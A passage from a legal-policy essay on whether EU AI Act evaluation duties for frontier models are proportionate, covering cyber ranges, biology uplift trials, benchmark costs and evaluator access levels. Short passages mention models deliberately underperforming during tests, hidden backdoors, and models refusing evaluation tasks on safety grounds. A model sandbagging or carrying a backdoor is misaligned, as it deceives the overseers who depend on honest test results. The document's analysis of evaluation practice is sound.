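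Zero Energy meets the criterion of specificity. OpenAI's "Critical" rating for cyber risk depends partly on whether a model can devise and carry out a new attack on a hardened target from a high-level goal, and the range tests almost exactly that. It is only partly realistic. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists the differences from a real company: no security staff were watching, the network was smaller than most, and it had no cloud systems or real users. There was also a lapse in rigour, because a setup error gave the models more access at the start than the institute had intended. The institute disclosed the error and plans to test the two starting points separately next time.

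The range clearly separated the two Astra models from GPT-5.6 Sol, but its sensitivity is limited because no future model can score higher than 12 out of 12. Time and cost can still distinguish models that pass. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra needed a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per success, against 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. A regulator that recorded only pass or fail would miss that the newer model's median time is almost three times as fast.

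Such a test costs far more to build than to run. At the median price, all 12 runs of GPT-6.2 Astra used about $2,000 worth of computing, which is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size. The range took five months to design and build, and the strongest models exhausted it the first time the institute used it. If a hard test lasts for only one generation of models, somebody has to pay for a new one every few months.

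Other tests can still measure improvement in the most capable models. FrontierCyber, a test by the evaluation company Irregular, gives models real software and hardware to attack. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that success on FrontierCyber's hard challenges rose from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 39% for GPT-6 Astra, and that neither model solved any challenge in the top "Elite" category. However, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14% of the easy challenges, 15% of the medium ones and 17% of the hard ones, so the difficulty labels did not match how hard the challenges were for that model. A provider contesting an order based on such a test could fairly ask how the evaluators assigned the labels.

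The pace of change also affects the legal question. Courts judge a measure by the facts at the time the authority adopted it, so an order that named Zero Energy in October 2026 would not have become unlawful in December. A new order in 2027 that relied on the same range to compare the strongest models would be harder to defend. Article 55 avoids much of this problem because it names no test and requires the "state of the art". A provider that keeps using a saturated benchmark is arguably breaching that duty, so it can hardly cite the benchmark's weakness to challenge the duty.

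### Uplift trials in biology

For biological weapons, evaluators cannot simulate a real attack, and the main worry is that a model could help someone without training. Human uplift trials test this directly, but two trials from February 2026 support different conclusions.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compared novices who could use language models with novices who had only the internet. The participants worked at computers on eight sets of problems relevant to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Those with a model were 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Four of the problem sets had scores from experts who used only the internet, and the novices with models beat the experts on three of them. About 90% of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information from the models despite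 the safeguards.

The second trial took place in a real laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes it as the largest public randomised trial of its kind, since earlier hands-on studies had ten participants or fewer. In the summer of 2025, the researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to work with or without language models on tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from genetic material. They registered their analysis plan before they knew who had been in which group, and independent judges decided which attempts had succeeded. The main result showed no significant benefit from the models. Of the novices with models, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. Novices with models did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks. In cell culture, for example, 69% of them succeeded,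 compared with 55% of the internet-only group, a difference that just missed statistical significance.

A provider might cite the null result to argue that its model poses no biological risk, or that tests on a computer exaggerate the danger. The second argument is stronger, because a model that helps people answer questions about laboratory work may not help them do the work, which is harder. But the two trials differed in their participants, tasks and models, so the gap between their results does not show how much computer tests exaggerate the danger.

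The first argument is stronger than the trial's results justify. The percentages represent about four people in one group and five in the other. The work was so hard that almost everyone failed, so the main measure was unlikely to detect a moderate benefit. The researchers estimated that models raised the success rate on a typical task 1.4-fold, but the plausible range ran from a reduction of about a quarter to more than a doubling. In the *Science* paper's terms, the trial was unusually realistic and rigorous, but its main measure was not very sensitive, and its tests of intermediate steps were more informative.

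The models in that trial were also from mid-2025, and AI companies had released stronger ones before the results came out. Uplift trials produce the most relevant evidence about misuse, but they take so long that the evidence often concerns an outdated model. A court would probably still consider the trials suitable, because a regulator can learn something useful even from a null result, in this case that hands-on skill was still a barrier for novices in 2025. An order to complete a trial before a release would raise harder questions about delay, which belong to the later steps of the proportionality test.

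### When a model fails the test

Zhang also found that models working alone often did better than novices using them. Because the volunteers did not draw out the models' full abilities, a trial that depends on volunteers can understate how much a model could help someone more skilled. Evaluators call this problem under-elicitation, and it affects every kind of test.

The most basic evaluation tests a model without tools. *Frontier Lag* (2026) describes what Apollo Research named the "evals gap" in 2024, where models that fail when given a bare question often succeed with better tools and instructions. Results also depend on computing power. The AI Security Institute gave models up to 100 million tokens (the small units of text that a model reads and writes) for each attempt at The Last Ones, and Claude Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached that limit. The institute also acknowledged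 that GPT-5.6 Sol, which clearly failed Zero Energy, might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions.

Average scores can understate what a model is able to do. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) argues that policymakers need to know the most a model can achieve, because something possible only in favourable conditions today may soon be common. A few long attempts can show this better than hundreds of short ones, since a person can step in when an obstacle unrelated to the ability being tested, such as a CAPTCHA, stops the model. The paper also notes that benchmarks can overstate ability, because their tasks resemble those that companies can easily train models on.

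The Code of Practice requires providers to match the effort of a realistic misuser, but it is hard to check whether they have. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company 75% for justifying its elicitation methods. The company tied its effort to the resources of likely attackers, but did not state what resources it assumed or how much computing power it used.

Repetition matters for the same reason. Suppose a model fails all 12 of its runs on a range. If the runs are independent, its true success rate could still be as high as 22%, because a model with that rate would fail 12 times in a row about once in 20 tries. An attacker who made ten attempts with such a model would have a better than 90% chance of succeeding at least once. If each attempt cost a few hundred dollars, all ten would cost only a few thousand.

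Models may also behave differently during testing, and a model could in principle do badly on purpose. Evaluators may not be able to fix this by trying harder. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) argues that behavioural tests show the minimum a model can do, and show the maximum only if the model cooperates. Evaluators who conclude from such tests alone that a model lacks an ability are therefore assuming that it cooperated.

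### Whether a test that cannot rule out danger is suitable

These problems support a serious objection to evaluation duties. The public wants to know whether a model is safe, and an evaluation cannot establish this. A model that passes every test may still be dangerous because the evaluators used too few tokens or asked the wrong question, or because the model deliberately underperformed. On this view, the law makes companies pay for evaluations that do not protect the public.

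The objection sets too high a legal standard. The fingerprint checks in *Schwarz* also failed to catch everyone, and the Court of Justice asked only whether they significantly reduced the risk. Evaluations are also more informative than the objection suggests. Success is strong evidence that a model has a capability, even if failure is weak evidence that it lacks one. After Zero Energy, nobody can reasonably doubt that GPT-6.2 Astra can attack a hardened network in those conditions. Some failures are informative too. Mougan and colleagues point out that a model which clearly fails a simplified task is unlikely to manage the real one. If evaluators show a model exactly where the flaw in a program is and it still cannot exploit the flaw, there is good reason to think it could not have found and exploited it alone. However, the strongest models now pass the easy tests, at least in cybersecurity,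 so these reassuring failures are becoming rare for the models that the AI Act is most concerned with.

The reply from *Schwarz* is limited, however, because a reassuring evaluation can change what a provider does, whereas a fingerprint check left border guards no less careful than before. The result may then be worse than having no test. Suppose 100 dangerous models would each cause one serious incident if released without safeguards, and safeguards prevent 80% of incidents. If a test detects 60 of the models and the provider adds safeguards only to those, the detected models cause 12 incidents and the 40 missed models cause 40, for a total of 52.

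- If providers would otherwise have released all 100 models without safeguards, the test has cut the number of incidents from 100 to 52.
- If they would otherwise have put safeguards on all of them, it has raised the number from 20 to 52.

The figures are invented, but the same test is suitable in the first case and counterproductive in the second. Saving on unnecessary safeguards is therefore a real benefit of evaluation only when a test catches most of the dangerous models. The AI Act partially protects against false reassurance. Article 55 imposes the duty to mitigate risks separately from the duty to evaluate, so a good test result does not by itself release a provider from mitigation. The AI Office could strengthen this protection by requiring providers to explain how much a failed attempt proves and to report the number of runs, the token budget and the tools used.

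The reply also fails when nobody acts on a result. In the UK, the Zero Energy findings had effects within days. The NCSC warned in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that progress in AI changes the risk for all organisations. OpenAI had told The Guardian that it launched GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards for risky cyber requests and extra vetting for users who want broader access. Safeguards had already improved with the previous model, GPT-6 Astra. According to OpenAI, it refused 91.5% of a set of requests meant to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but still let about one in twelve through.

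None of those steps followed from a legal duty to act on the test. In the EU, a provider that finds a danger must mitigate it, but an alarming result from the provider's tests only gives the Commission a reason to investigate. Under Article 93, the Commission cannot request mitigation measures until it has done its own evaluation of the model. If the Commission collected such results for years and never followed them up, a provider could argue, citing *Hartlauer*, that the Commission was not pursuing its protective aim consistently. This would probably not invalidate Article 55, since the legislature gave the Commission the means to act.

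The argument is stronger against a single order. An evaluation helps prevent harm only if at least one possible result would change what somebody does. An order to run Zero Energy on GPT-6.2 Astra again under the same conditions would almost certainly fail that condition, because the result is already known. An order to run it with defenders watching the network could change what the Commission asks of OpenAI, so it would be much easier to justify.

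## Necessity: whether a lighter requirement would work as well

A suitable evaluation duty is still unlawful if an alternative would restrict the provider less and achieve the aim at least as well. The court can consider a cheaper but weaker evaluation only later, when it balances the duty's burden against its benefit.

The *Schwarz* passport case shows how strict these conditions are. The only real alternative to fingerprints raised in the case was an iris scan, which failed both. The Court of Justice saw nothing to suggest that iris scans would intrude less on people's rights, and it noted that the technology was less advanced and considerably more expensive.

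Whether a lighter requirement would work as well depends on how the Commission describes its aim. If it only wants a rough idea of whether a model knows about software flaws, a cheap quiz may be enough. If it wants to know with high confidence, before release, whether the model can break into a company's network, few lighter tests will be enough. A provider should therefore ask the Commission to state how much certainty it needs before arguing about which tests are necessary.

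### The efficient frontier

Mougan and colleagues represent the necessity rule as a graph, plotting each possible evaluation by its effectiveness and the burden it imposes. Each curve represents a method, and each point on the curve is one version of that method, for example with more samples or more advanced testing techniques (European Commission, 2026). An evaluation is necessary if no other evaluation is at least as effective and less burdensome. Economists call the set of such evaluations a Pareto frontier.

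Suppose a regulator could score four tests on both scales:

| Test | Effectiveness | Burden | On the frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 10 | Yes |
| B | 60 | 40 | Yes |
| C | 55 | 70 | No, because B is more effective and less burdensome |
| D | 62 | 400 | Yes |

Test C is unnecessary. The provider cannot defeat a requirement to run B by pointing to A, because A reveals less. D also counts as necessary, although it is barely more effective than B and ten times as burdensome. The necessity step excludes wasteful tests but does not limit how thorough a regulator may be, so only the next step, strict proportionality, can rule out D.

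In this model, a test's burden combines the resources needed to develop and run it, such as staff, time and computing power, with its intrusiveness, for instance whether evaluators need sensitive parts of the AI model or disrupt a service that customers use. A test that costs $100 but requires the AI model's weights may therefore be more burdensome than a $10,000 test through an API.

The paper compares evaluations only with other evaluations. A court could also consider alternatives without testing, such as liability for damage.

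### Three cyber tests compared

Mougan and colleagues apply the model to one scenario, in which a criminal uses an AI model to find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software. They compare three public tests.

*HonestCyberEval* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2024) tested AI models on attacking a version of the web server Nginx in which the organisers of a US government competition had planted flaws. The researchers gave each model the files that contained the flaw and named the type of error to trigger. A model had up to 15 attempts and could learn from its failures.

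*BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) tested models on flaws that companies had paid people $10 to $30,485 for reporting. The models had to find a flaw without being told what it was, exploit a flaw that the researchers had described, or repair one.

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tests models on flaws that Google's automated testing service found in widely used software. The model receives a short description of the flaw and the program's source code, and must write an input that makes the program crash. An attempt counts only if the input crashes the old version but not the repaired one, so the score does not depend on anyone's judgement.

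| | HonestCyberEval | BountyBench | CyberGym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 14 flaws in one program | 40 flaws in 25 systems, 120 tasks | 1,507 flaws in 188 projects |
| Best published result | 13 of 14 (o1-preview) | 12.5% found, 67.5% exploited, 90% repaired (different agents) | 17.9% on the full set, 22.0% on a 300-task sample |
| Cost of running one model | Under $2 to $327 | About $78 to $862 | About $3,000 |

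The BountyBench figures are the sum of the published token costs for the three kinds of task. All the results come from models released in 2024 and 2025, and current models are far stronger.

According to Mougan and colleagues, each method has some versions that no alternative beats on every measure. HonestCyberEval is cheap and easy to set up. Because it gives the model so much help, failure is informative, but success is weak evidence of what the model could do without hints. BountyBench is closer to how security experts work and covers more of an attack, but it requires setting up several complex systems. CyberGym covers far more vulnerabilities, so its results are statistically more reliable. A provider required to run one of them therefore cannot avoid the requirement just by pointing to another.

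The published costs complicate this ranking. Running CyberGym's random sample of 300 tasks would cost about $600 at the same price per task, less than the most expensive BountyBench run. Most of BountyBench's cost is labour, because adding a system or task can take tens of hours. If each of the 25 systems and 40 flaws took ten hours, building the test would have taken 650 hours, or about four months of one person's work. A provider that downloads the finished test avoids most of this work, so the Commission could reduce the burden considerably by supplying tests itself.

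Whether a lighter test would work as well also changes as models and tests improve. A model from 2024 already solved 13 of the 14 HonestCyberEval tasks, so the provider of a much stronger model cannot plausibly offer HonestCyberEval as a substitute for a harder test. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test with 920 real flaws in 139 projects, in which models must find a flaw, prove that it exists and repair it. If a test like this gave better information for the same burden, an order to run the older CyberGym would become hard to defend.

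### Why "equally effective" is hard to prove

CyberGym tests models on almost 38 times as many software flaws as BountyBench, but it covers only memory errors, mainly in programs written in C and C++. BountyBench includes other kinds of flaws, such as one in a website that lets one customer delete another customer's project. A model could be poor at exploiting memory errors but good at exploiting flaws like that one, so neither test is as effective as the other in every respect.

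Uplift trials raise the same problem. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* that safety research should focus on measuring uplift. A question set costs far less than a trial with volunteers, but it does not measure uplift, so a provider cannot use it to answer the same question.

If a lighter alternative must match a test on every dimension, almost any test with one unusual merit will count as necessary, and providers will nearly always lose. If the regulator instead combines the dimensions into a single score, the result depends on the weight it gives each one, which science alone cannot settle.

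Measurement error also makes necessity harder to judge, because a smaller test can be as effective as a larger one for some models but not for others. Suppose a regulator regards a model as dangerous if it can solve half of CyberGym's tasks, and the model scores 20%. The margin of error is about 2 percentage points on the full set and 4.5 on the 300-task sample. Both tests show that the model is well below the line, so the full set is unnecessary for this decision. If the model scores 47%, the sample's margin is about 5.6 points, so the model could be on either side of the line. The full set, with a margin of 2.5 points, would still place it just below.

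How evaluators run a test can matter more than which test they choose. In CyberGym, GPT-5 solved 7.7% of tasks with minimal reasoning and 22.0% with high reasoning. Four agent programs built on GPT-4.1 had similar scores but solved different tasks, and together they solved 18.4%, nearly twice as many as the best of them alone. In BountyBench, one of OpenAI's agents refused on safety grounds 14.1% of the time, and such refusals can make a model look less capable than it is.

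The burden of a test is also uncertain. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) estimated that Cybench cost $197.14 to run on GPT-4.5 and $1.57 on DeepSeek-R1. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports a 33-fold difference in cost on identical tasks, depending on how the agent was set up. A regulator therefore cannot use a single ranking of tests by burden for every provider.

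Mougan and colleagues suggest measuring several aspects of effectiveness separately, stating the uncertainty of each, and then judging whether the remaining differences between the tests matter for the risk in question. If they are negligible, only the least burdensome test is necessary. This is sensible, but deciding which differences are negligible is a value judgement within a step that looks technical, and it will often determine the outcome of the case.

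### What evaluations cost

Automated tests are cheap compared with training a frontier model. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2026), 21,730 attempts by nine models on nine benchmarks cost about $40,000, or less than $2 each. Long tasks cost much more. *AutoformBench* (2026), a November test of whether models can translate advanced mathematics into a form that computers can check, cost $125,606 for nine models, or about $14,000 per model and $41 per attempt. It does not test dangerous capabilities, but it gives an idea of what long agent tasks now cost.

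Failed attempts accounted for 62% of its cost, and more than half went on the 125 problems that at most one model could solve. A provider could save a lot of money by dropping the hardest tasks, but the cheaper version would not be equally effective, because those tasks show where the strongest models reach their limits.

Staff usually cost more than computing. The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI policy, estimated these costs during the negotiations on the AI Act. In The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), internal evaluations would need five extra employees for at least three months, at San Francisco salaries. The estimates, which rise with the computing power used in training, were:

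- €362,500 to €644,042 for internal evaluations
- €101,162 to €410,201 for external evaluations
- €360,000 for documentation and quality management.

The total cost was between 0.07% and 1.34% of the investment in a model, with the highest share for the smallest models. The Future Society called these costs negligible. It was arguing for stricter rules, but it based its figures on a draft that was more demanding than the final Act. The estimate's main omissions are the cost of a delayed release and the risk of leaked secrets.

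External evaluations may also cost more than they now appear to. METR accepts no funding from AI companies, although it uses a significant amount of free computing from them. Providers' costs will rise if a legal duty creates a market in which they pay for evaluators' time.

Delay is likely to be the burden that providers feel most. The Code of Practice treats 20 business days as appropriate for most external evaluations. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that external evaluators had only about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so meeting the Code's standard could add about three weeks. A provider can reduce the delay by letting evaluators start on an unfinished version, but that version may differ from the one it releases.

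Waiting would also save money. The talk *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* estimates that the cost of using a given capability falls between nine-fold and 900-fold each year. At the lower rate, a $3,000 test would cost about $330 a year later. But the price also falls for attackers, so a regulator that waits for cheap tests learns about the danger when misuse is cheap too.

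### Alternatives to a legal duty

A provider challenging Article 55 or the compute threshold would propose alternatives that replace the evaluation duty or change who has to comply. In *Amazon v Commission*, discussed in a later section, the General Court considered proposed alternatives to another set of EU duties.

Voluntary testing would spare providers the paperwork and the threat of fines and leave them free to choose their methods, but it works only for companies that want to take part. METR's *Evaluation reports* lists 11 reports between September 2024 and November 2025. Eight were partnerships, all with Anthropic or OpenAI. The other three covered the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen, which METR could test without the companies' involvement because the models' weights were public. METR could not have done the same with a closed model whose developer refused.

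Voluntary testing also has no minimum quality. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, describes the standard set by the Code's safety chapter as going "far beyond current industry practices". *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice* collects passages relevant to the draft Code's measures from the public documents of more than a dozen companies, but does not judge whether the companies comply. A provider weakens its case if it answers that it already does most of what the Code requires, because a duty to do what it already does adds little burden.

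**Disclosure without testing** would require companies to publish which tests they had run, if any. It would cost little and could be useful. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares three of the most detailed company reports on chemical and biological testing with a reporting standard, and notes that publishing methods lets outsiders review them. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares eight developers' practices with the Code's rules on elicitation.

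Such comparisons depend on what companies choose to test and report. A company that has not tested its model for biological risks has no results to disclose, and having to publish bad results gives companies a reason not to look for them. Disclosure is also hard to verify. In *Who checks what AI can do?*, Holz credits AI companies for reporting the recent security incidents at their laboratories, but points out that nobody outside could have discovered or checked what had happened.

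**Liability after the harm** would be a lighter requirement, because it would spare every provider whose model never causes damage and let each company choose its own precautions. But it would not work as well. If the aim is information before release, liability provides none. If the aim is to prevent harm, the threat of damages deters a company only up to the amount it can pay. Suppose a company worth €10 billion has a model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing €100 billion in damage. The expected damage is €100 million, but the company expects to pay only €10 million, so it has no financial reason to spend €50 million on removing the risk.

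The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers software in products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, but only individuals can claim under it, so a hospital or bank damaged in a cyberattack could not. The Commission dropped a separate directive on AI liability in 2025. Victims would in any case have to show that the model contributed to the harm, which is easier if somebody tested it beforehand.

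A capability trigger would keep the evaluation duty but apply it only to models that had shown certain abilities, instead of presuming risk from training compute. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, makes a similar recommendation, to reserve the more rigorous and costly safety tests for models that reach a set capability level or that companies intend for high-risk uses.

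A capability trigger would spare a provider whose large model turned out to be weak. It could also protect the public better by catching dangerous models below the compute threshold. However, someone must test a model to find out whether it meets the trigger, so the trigger is itself an evaluation duty, though a lighter one, and it would have to cover more companies. A provider can also calculate its training compute before the model is finished, whereas a capability score depends on how hard evaluators try. Vanschoren himself warns that a model with unremarkable general scores may still have dangerous tendencies.

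The AI Act already contains part of this alternative, because a provider above the compute threshold can argue that its model is an exception. If the Commission rejected every such argument without looking at test results, providers would have a much stronger case that the threshold goes further than necessary.

### Lighter ways to run an evaluation

Under the remaining alternatives, someone would still have to test the model, but the test would be less intrusive. These alternatives are more promising for providers, particularly when they challenge a single order, because a less intrusive test sometimes loses little information.

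#### Internal instead of external evaluators

A provider that tests its own model avoids paying and supervising external evaluators, and does not have to share its secrets with them. Its staff also know the model best. External evaluators given one week of API access may well find less than the provider's own team, in which case external testing is not clearly more effective.

A provider cannot evaluate its own model independently. Outside evaluators may notice problems that the provider's methods miss, and the provider cannot select only its best results if someone else runs the test. The European Commission considers it crucial that evaluators are free from the provider's managerial, financial or operational influence, and is developing a system for scoring their independence and qualifications.

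A lighter compromise would be for the provider to run the tests and for outsiders to examine the full records. This preserves much of the independent scrutiny, but the outsiders cannot try an attack that nobody at the company thought of. That limitation probably matters for a new model with unfamiliar abilities, though it may be negligible for a minor update to a well-tested model.

#### API access instead of deeper access

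Charnock and colleagues divide external evaluators' access to a model into three levels. Evaluators with black-box access see only the model's outputs. Grey-box access adds some information about its inner workings, and white-box access gives full access to them.

| Level | What evaluators can use | When the paper suggests it | What could leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 (black-box) | The model's answers and reasoning, including versions without safety training or filters | Minor updates or low systemic risk | Harmful output from unrestricted versions |
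| AL2 (grey-box) | Also further training on the evaluators' data, and the probability of each word the model could produce next | Significant jumps in capability | Clues to the model's design, and ways around its safeguards |
| AL3 (white-box) | Also the model's internal signals, and full reports of the company's own tests | Very large jumps, or when the release decision depends on the result | Enough detail to reconstruct parts of the model |

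The first two levels include at least 20 business days, and the third includes more. Charnock and colleagues match the three levels to the Code's standards of "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" methods. This is their own reading, and they accept that others may disagree.

Deeper access can make a test more accurate and sometimes faster. If a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 1,000 attempts, a black-box evaluator needs about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. An evaluator with grey-box access, who can see the model's output probabilities, may be able to estimate the chance of a short answer directly. A provider that wants a shorter evaluation could therefore offer grey-box access, though this would only partly make up for the lost time. With white-box access, evaluators can find some problems that other methods mostly miss,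 such as a backdoor, a hidden instruction that changes the model's behaviour when a certain phrase appears. Backdoors would be hard to find through black-box testing even with complete information about the training data.

A provider can build grey-box tools and some white-box tools into an API while keeping the weights on its own servers, or it can invite evaluators to work on site. Either would reduce the risk of theft with little loss of information, so a provider ordered to hand over a copy of its weights should propose one of these. If the Commission cannot name something it would learn only from having the copy, the order is probably unnecessary.

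A provider that offers only black-box access has a weaker case, at least for a model with new and dangerous abilities. But most evidence for white-box methods comes from models with public weights. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluators who had tried these methods on a closed model, so the Commission would have to argue that the benefits carry over to closed models.

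#### Reusing existing results

If a trustworthy evaluator has already run the same test on the same model, repeating it costs the provider money, takes weeks of staff time and exposes its secrets again, while producing almost no new information. The Court of Justice has long objected to this kind of duplication. In *Biologische Producten* (1981), a company had sold a product in the Netherlands without the approval that Dutch pesticide law required, although the product was already lawfully on the market in France. The Court let the Netherlands insist on its own approval, but held that the authorities could not unnecessarily demand laboratory tests that had already been done in another member state if the results were available to them.

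The analogy has limits, because that case concerned trade between member states, and much of the public testing of frontier models takes place in the UK, outside the EU. Christoph (2026) explains in *The EU's Real AI Leverage* that without common standards, a regulator in Ottawa or Singapore cannot simply rely on a report written for the AI Office. Nor can the AI Office simply rely on a report written for them. He proposes a standard summary that would state which version of the model the evaluators tested, what access they had, how they drew out its abilities, which statistics they used and which hazards they covered. A provider whose report includes these details, rather than only a pass mark, has a strong argument against a second test.

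An earlier model's evaluation results are useful for assessing a newer model mainly when they show a dangerous capability. If a model could break into a hardened network, its more capable successor probably can too. A clean result is weaker evidence about the successor. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol never broke into the Zero Energy range, but the newer GPT-6 Astra always did. Reusing results is therefore least convincing after the previous model gets a clean result, which is when providers would most like to do it.

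The AI Act limits the reuse of foreign evaluations. The Commission needs its own evaluation before it can request measures against a systemic risk, so even an alarming foreign report is not enough. It could still avoid most of the duplication by starting from the foreign results and testing only the questions they don't answer.

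## Strict proportionality: weighing the burden against the benefit

A suitable and necessary evaluation can still be unlawful if its burden is excessive relative to what it reveals. Test D in the efficient-frontier example could fail for this reason, because it revealed barely more than test B at ten times the burden.

Strict proportionality requires weighing the burden on the provider, including delay and the exposure of secrets, against the benefit of the evaluation. That benefit is only the part of the harm feared by the regulator that the evaluation helps to prevent, plus whatever the provider saves on unnecessary safeguards.

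### The model's risk and the provider's means

Mougan and colleagues would reject an evaluation at this step if its burden is in "manifest imbalance" with its informational value. The regulator should then consider a less burdensome test that reveals less.

The acceptable burden depends on the model's risk profile. Mougan and colleagues want regulators to use the latest estimate of how likely and severe the harm is, and to consider how confident they are in it. Before testing, regulators would rely on early signs such as the training data, the development techniques and the planned release. A model trained on a lot of virology data and released with public weights would justify more biological testing than a similar model available only through a monitored API.

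The burden also depends on the provider's size. A €2 million evaluation costs 0.01% of annual turnover for a company that earns €20 billion, and 10% for one that earns €20 million. The AI Act's preamble calls for simpler ways for small companies to comply. However, a small company's model can be just as dangerous as a large one's, so a weaker test may be the wrong concession. The AI Office could instead supply the test or pay for it, which would lower the burden without losing information.

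Mougan and colleagues would also consider how far a provider caused its own difficulties. If a company announces a launch date before it has found any evaluators, it is partly responsible for the delay, and the regulator can give that delay less weight.

### Starting with cheap tests

To avoid misjudging the balance, Mougan and colleagues suggest testing in tiers. The regulator begins with cheap, unintrusive methods such as multiple-choice questions. If the model clearly fails, testing can stop. If the result is inconclusive, the model gets nearly everything right, or there are signs of higher risk, the evaluators move on to more realistic tasks with tools and longer running times. They continue until they are confident enough in their risk estimate. In the cyber example, a regulator might require HonestCyberEval at first, and BountyBench or CyberGym only if there were signs of higher risk.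 The Code of Practice similarly makes more extensive evaluations depend on the results of lighter ones.

Testing models in stages can save a lot of money. Suppose that a quiz costs €1,000, an agent test €50,000 and a human uplift trial €2 million, and that testing ends after the quiz for 80% of models and after the agent test for another 15%. The average cost per model is then €111,000, compared with about €2.05 million if every model took all three.

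But tiered testing also ends too early for some dangerous models. If the quiz and the agent test each miss one dangerous model in ten, independently of each other, 19% never reach the trial. Even modest evidence of danger on either test should therefore be enough to move a model to the next tier.

Testing in sequence also takes longer. Three rounds of 20 business days take about 12 weeks in sequence but could take four in parallel. A provider in a hurry might prefer to run all three at once, and the regulator has little reason to refuse.

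The lowest tier may be pointless for the strongest models. A current frontier model would almost certainly pass HonestCyberEval, so a regulator could reasonably start with a harder test. Tiers also do not determine when to stop testing, because a very capable model may keep passing tests without revealing its limits. Mougan and colleagues give considerable weight to reaching adequate confidence, in line with the precautionary principle, but accept that the final choice of test is a value judgement.

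### Alexy's weight formula

The German legal philosopher Robert Alexy has tried to give such judgements a clear structure. His "law of balancing" states that the more a measure harms one right or principle, the more important it must be to satisfy the other. In *On Balancing and Subsumption* (2003), he turned this into a formula:

**W = (Iᵢ · Wᵢ · Rᵢ) / (Iⱼ · Wⱼ · Rⱼ)**

For an evaluation order, *i* stands for the provider's right, such as the freedom to conduct a business, and *j* for the aim of protecting the public.

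- **I** is intensity. Iᵢ measures how severely the order interferes with the provider's right, and Iⱼ how severely public safety would suffer without the order. Each is light (1), moderate (2) or serious (4).
- **Wᵢ** and **Wⱼ** are abstract weights, meaning how important the right and the aim are in general, apart from the case. They can use the same scale. The right to life, for instance, weighs more than the general freedom to do as one likes. Equal weights cancel out.
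- **R** is the reliability of the factual assumptions on each side. They can be reliable (1), plausible (1/2) or not evidently false (1/4).

According to *Constitutional Rights and Proportionality* (2014), also by Alexy, the right prevails and the measure fails if the result is above 1, and the measure passes if it is below 1. A result of exactly 1 is a tie, and the state, especially the legislature, may decide either way. *Limited Review in Balancing Fundamental Rights* explains that a tie is not a violation because a measure is disproportionate only if the interference outweighs the aim.

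Alexy took the grades from German case law. The Federal Constitutional Court treated mandatory health warnings on tobacco as a light interference with producers' freedom and the health risks of smoking as a weighty reason for the warnings, so it called the result obvious. Alexy thinks a total ban on tobacco would be a serious interference.

Suppose now that the Commission fears that criminals could use a new model to attack hospitals and power grids. The harm would be serious (4), and the assumption that an evaluation would help prevent it is plausible (1/2). The abstract weights are equal and the burden on the provider is certain (1). The bottom of the formula is then 4 × 1/2 = 2, and the result depends on how intrusive the order is:

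- A cheap automated test through an API is a light interference (1). The result is 1/2, so the order passes.
- Several weeks of access to unreleased versions is a moderate interference (2). The result is 1, a tie.
- Handing over the model's weights is a serious interference (4). The result is 2, so the order fails.

The table shows what happens if the evidence is better or worse.

| Interference with the provider's right | Reliable evidence (1) | Plausible evidence (1/2) | Not evidently false (1/4) |
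|---|---|---|---|
| Light (1) | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Moderate (2) | 1/2 | 1 | 2 |
| Serious (4) | 1 | 2 | 4 |

With reliable evidence, the benefit equals the burden even for an order to hand over the model's weights. If the Commission's assumptions are merely not evidently false, only the least burdensome test is proportionate. This reflects Alexy's second law of balancing, under which a heavier interference needs more certain premises. The provider can therefore dispute that the model is dangerous or argue that nobody would act on the result, since either point would weaken the assumption that the evaluation protects the public.

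The formula can also be used to infer from a ruling how serious the court considered an interference. When the Federal Constitutional Court upheld Germany's criminal ban on cannabis in 1994, it accepted that the legislature's factual assumptions were uncertain but maintainable, which Alexy scores as 1/2. Since the danger to public health can score at most 4, he infers that the Court must have considered the ban no more than a moderate interference. Many people would call a criminal penalty a serious interference, and with that grade the ban would have failed. The formula helps locate this disagreement but does not resolve it.

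### Balancing under the AI Act

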